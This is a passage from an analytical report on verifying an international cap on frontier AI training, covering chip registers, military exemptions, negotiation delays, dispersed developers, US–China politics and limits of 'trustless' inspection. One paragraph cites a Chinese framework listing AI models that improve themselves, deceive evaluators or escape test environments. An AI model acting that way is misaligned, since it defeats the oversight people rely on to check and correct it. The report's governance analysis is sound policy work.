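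Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, governments might limit it or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI.

Alexander's comparison works well for a register of chips, but not for everything in the plan. The United States and China would eventually each be able to halt work in any of the registered data centres, and no foreign government has that power over American pharmacies. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Alexander accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom. To compensate, developers would have to publish their methods, so that many companies could build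 similar systems. But he worries that a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish.

The pressure to monitor more people would also grow as better methods let smaller machines do the same work. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving at their past rate, but say that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable. They would restrict research instead, which means watching some researchers. The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades may therefore have to choose between inspecting smaller machines, restricting research, and accepting that the agreement's limits will weaken.

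Scher and colleagues reply that a race threatens freedom more than the new government powers do, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument holds only if superintelligence is near and its developers could control it. Readers who doubt either will give more weight to the government powers, which an agreement would certainly create. Devices that report only a verdict can limit what inspectors learn about users, but preventing governments from using a chip register for other purposes would take laws, courts and an expiry date for the powers.

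### Would classified work be exempt?

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Fudan University takes this as a sign that AI development is moving to places inspectors cannot see. Running a finished model on a classified network would not break a limit on training, but the same chips could usually train one as well.

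Exempting military computing would make an agreement easier to sign and to check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that without an exemption, the checks would have to withstand determined attempts to defeat them. But an unlimited exemption would let a government move any forbidden run to a military site.

A compromise would exempt a limited number of military chips from inspection, so that their use stayed secret. If training runs of up to a year were capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, an exempt stock of fewer than about 6,300 H100s would be too small to break the cap. Armed forces that wanted a larger model could train it at an inspected site and then run it in secret. Baker and colleagues note that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses, which makes a small exemption more acceptable. The armed forces would still object if they needed far more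 than 6,300 chips to run their models.

Harack and colleagues' ratings support leaving weapons themselves out of a first agreement. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after the five years of work that could make rules on data centres verifiable. Countries would still have to negotiate the size of the military exemption. Equal numbers of chips would favour the country with better methods, because it could do more with each one. Each side would also have to let the other count chips at secret sites, or accept an estimate based on national totals.

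### Technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate

Anthropic has cited the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. The Fudan researchers object that missiles changed slowly, whereas developers update their models every few months or weeks, so several generations could pass before negotiators finished. This delay could greatly weaken a cap on training compute. Suppose talks on a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP take two years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the cap will allow models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the talks began. If they become ten times as efficient each year, which IFP considers possible, the figure will be 10²⁸ FLOP.

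The objection that rules will soon be out of date is strongest against rules that refer to particular models or tests. A chip register does not become obsolete when a developer releases a new model, and chip factories take years to build. Negotiators could also agree on a procedure for revising the cap instead of arguing over a number that will not stay current for long.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification (2023)* compares three types of nuclear agreement and concludes more generally that governments should build an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Inspectors would then already have visas, training and a list of sites when leaders decided to act. IFP similarly proposes that government and industry plan in advance for a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

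Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can permanently prevent violations of a limit set at a fixed level of computing or capability, because chips and methods will keep improving. They think verification should help governments understand the newest systems and prepare defences before similar ones spread. A slow negotiation could still achieve that if it finished before the next dangerous capability appeared.

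### Small and dispersed developers

The Fudan researchers argue that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. However, very few of these groups can train a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on scattered chips reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. If Grok 4 is taken as the frontier, that is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the size at which MIRI's ban begins. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly to limit government overreach, but acknowledge that computing on this scale could also be dangerous.

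Small groups can also use the models that larger ones release. Zhao notes that once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do little to withdraw them. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months. A limit on large runs can therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability without controlling who has it a year later.

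Large developers can also disperse by renting chips abroad. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. To cover such training, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need Thai cooperation or records from the company that rented out the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without wider enforcement, the next country could catch up with them in a couple of years.

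Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. Plan A would offer other countries a share of computing in return for joining. Friedman thinks such plans would lead to more bargaining than they allow for, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over chip production and could demand technology, exemptions or security guarantees. These governments are probably a bigger obstacle to a cap on the largest runs than small developers are.

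### Objections in Washington and Beijing

On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow AI development and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The ministry's spokesman answered that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to how Amodei framed the issue, not a position on any particular mechanism. He notes that Amodei's proposal also included blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing would weigh the proposal's effect on competition as well as safety.

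Chinese regulators recognise many of the same dangers. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, however. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so a large run might not be covered if the company kept the model for internal use. Zhao still considers the new dialogue with Washington meaningful, and suggests starting with incidents, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Chinese and American companies have already signed the same safety commitments, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

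President Trump opposes international regulation of AI. According to the Fudan analysis, he acknowledged in his executive order of 2 June that frontier models pose national security risks, but preferred voluntary partnerships to compulsory approval. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. The administration is evidently willing to impose strict controls when it holds the power itself. Accepting foreign inspections would be harder because it would have to share that power.

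In both the United States and China, some of the resistance comes from fear of the other country. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind. Verification could reduce that fear, but it would not satisfy officials who value a national lead for its own sake.

Even willing leaders would face constraints at home. Friedman argues that in Plan A each country suddenly has the other's strengths. Washington directs private industry as Beijing can, and Beijing opens its records to outside auditors. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, courts hear challenges, and the Senate must consent to a treaty. Public pressure could also produce a different policy. IFP reports that fourteen states are considering a moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict American computing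 without obtaining anything from China.

### Can verification be "trustless"?

Supporters of Plan A call its checks "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, and the body that rules on disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, according to Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule.

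Engineering can reduce the trust each of these requires, but it leaves a decision for the parties:

| What the parties have to trust | What engineering can do | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The first count of chips | Compare declarations with sales records and serial numbers | How large an unexplained difference to accept |
| Monitoring equipment | Let each side watch the parts that the other controls | Who may install, repair and replace it |
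| Inspectors | Automate routine checks so that fewer people enter | Who may serve, and where they may go |
| The classification of work | Distinguish training from inference in most cases | Whether safety research, for example, counts against a limit |
| Rulings | Give both sides the same protected records | Who decides, and whether the accused has a veto |
| Restraint from spying | Release only a verdict | What follows if secrets leak |

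"Trustless" is therefore an exaggeration, but a government that would never believe its rival's word might believe its own instruments. The choice of inspectors also matters. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international bodies carried out a disproportionate share of inspections under past arms agreements between adversaries, which suggests that both sides valued an inspectorate's credibility. The paper recommends starting with government inspections of AI companies under bilateral agreements, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

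Officials can also fail to act on good evidence. Algorism, a project that promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems, observes in an essay drafted with AI tools that in many of Plan A's failure scenarios, the monitoring works, but officials defer to companies or approve systems whose dangers they underestimate.

Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show whether a party has broken a rule but cannot give that party a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and the balance of power change. According to him, Plan A estimates a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, a deal made in 2029 would have about a 49% chance of lasting intact until 2040.

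He would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and domestic laws that outlast a change of leader. He would also have a third party settle disputes. The two governments could agree on that third party and on the other open questions in the table before accepting any limit. They are more likely to choose fair rules then, because neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.
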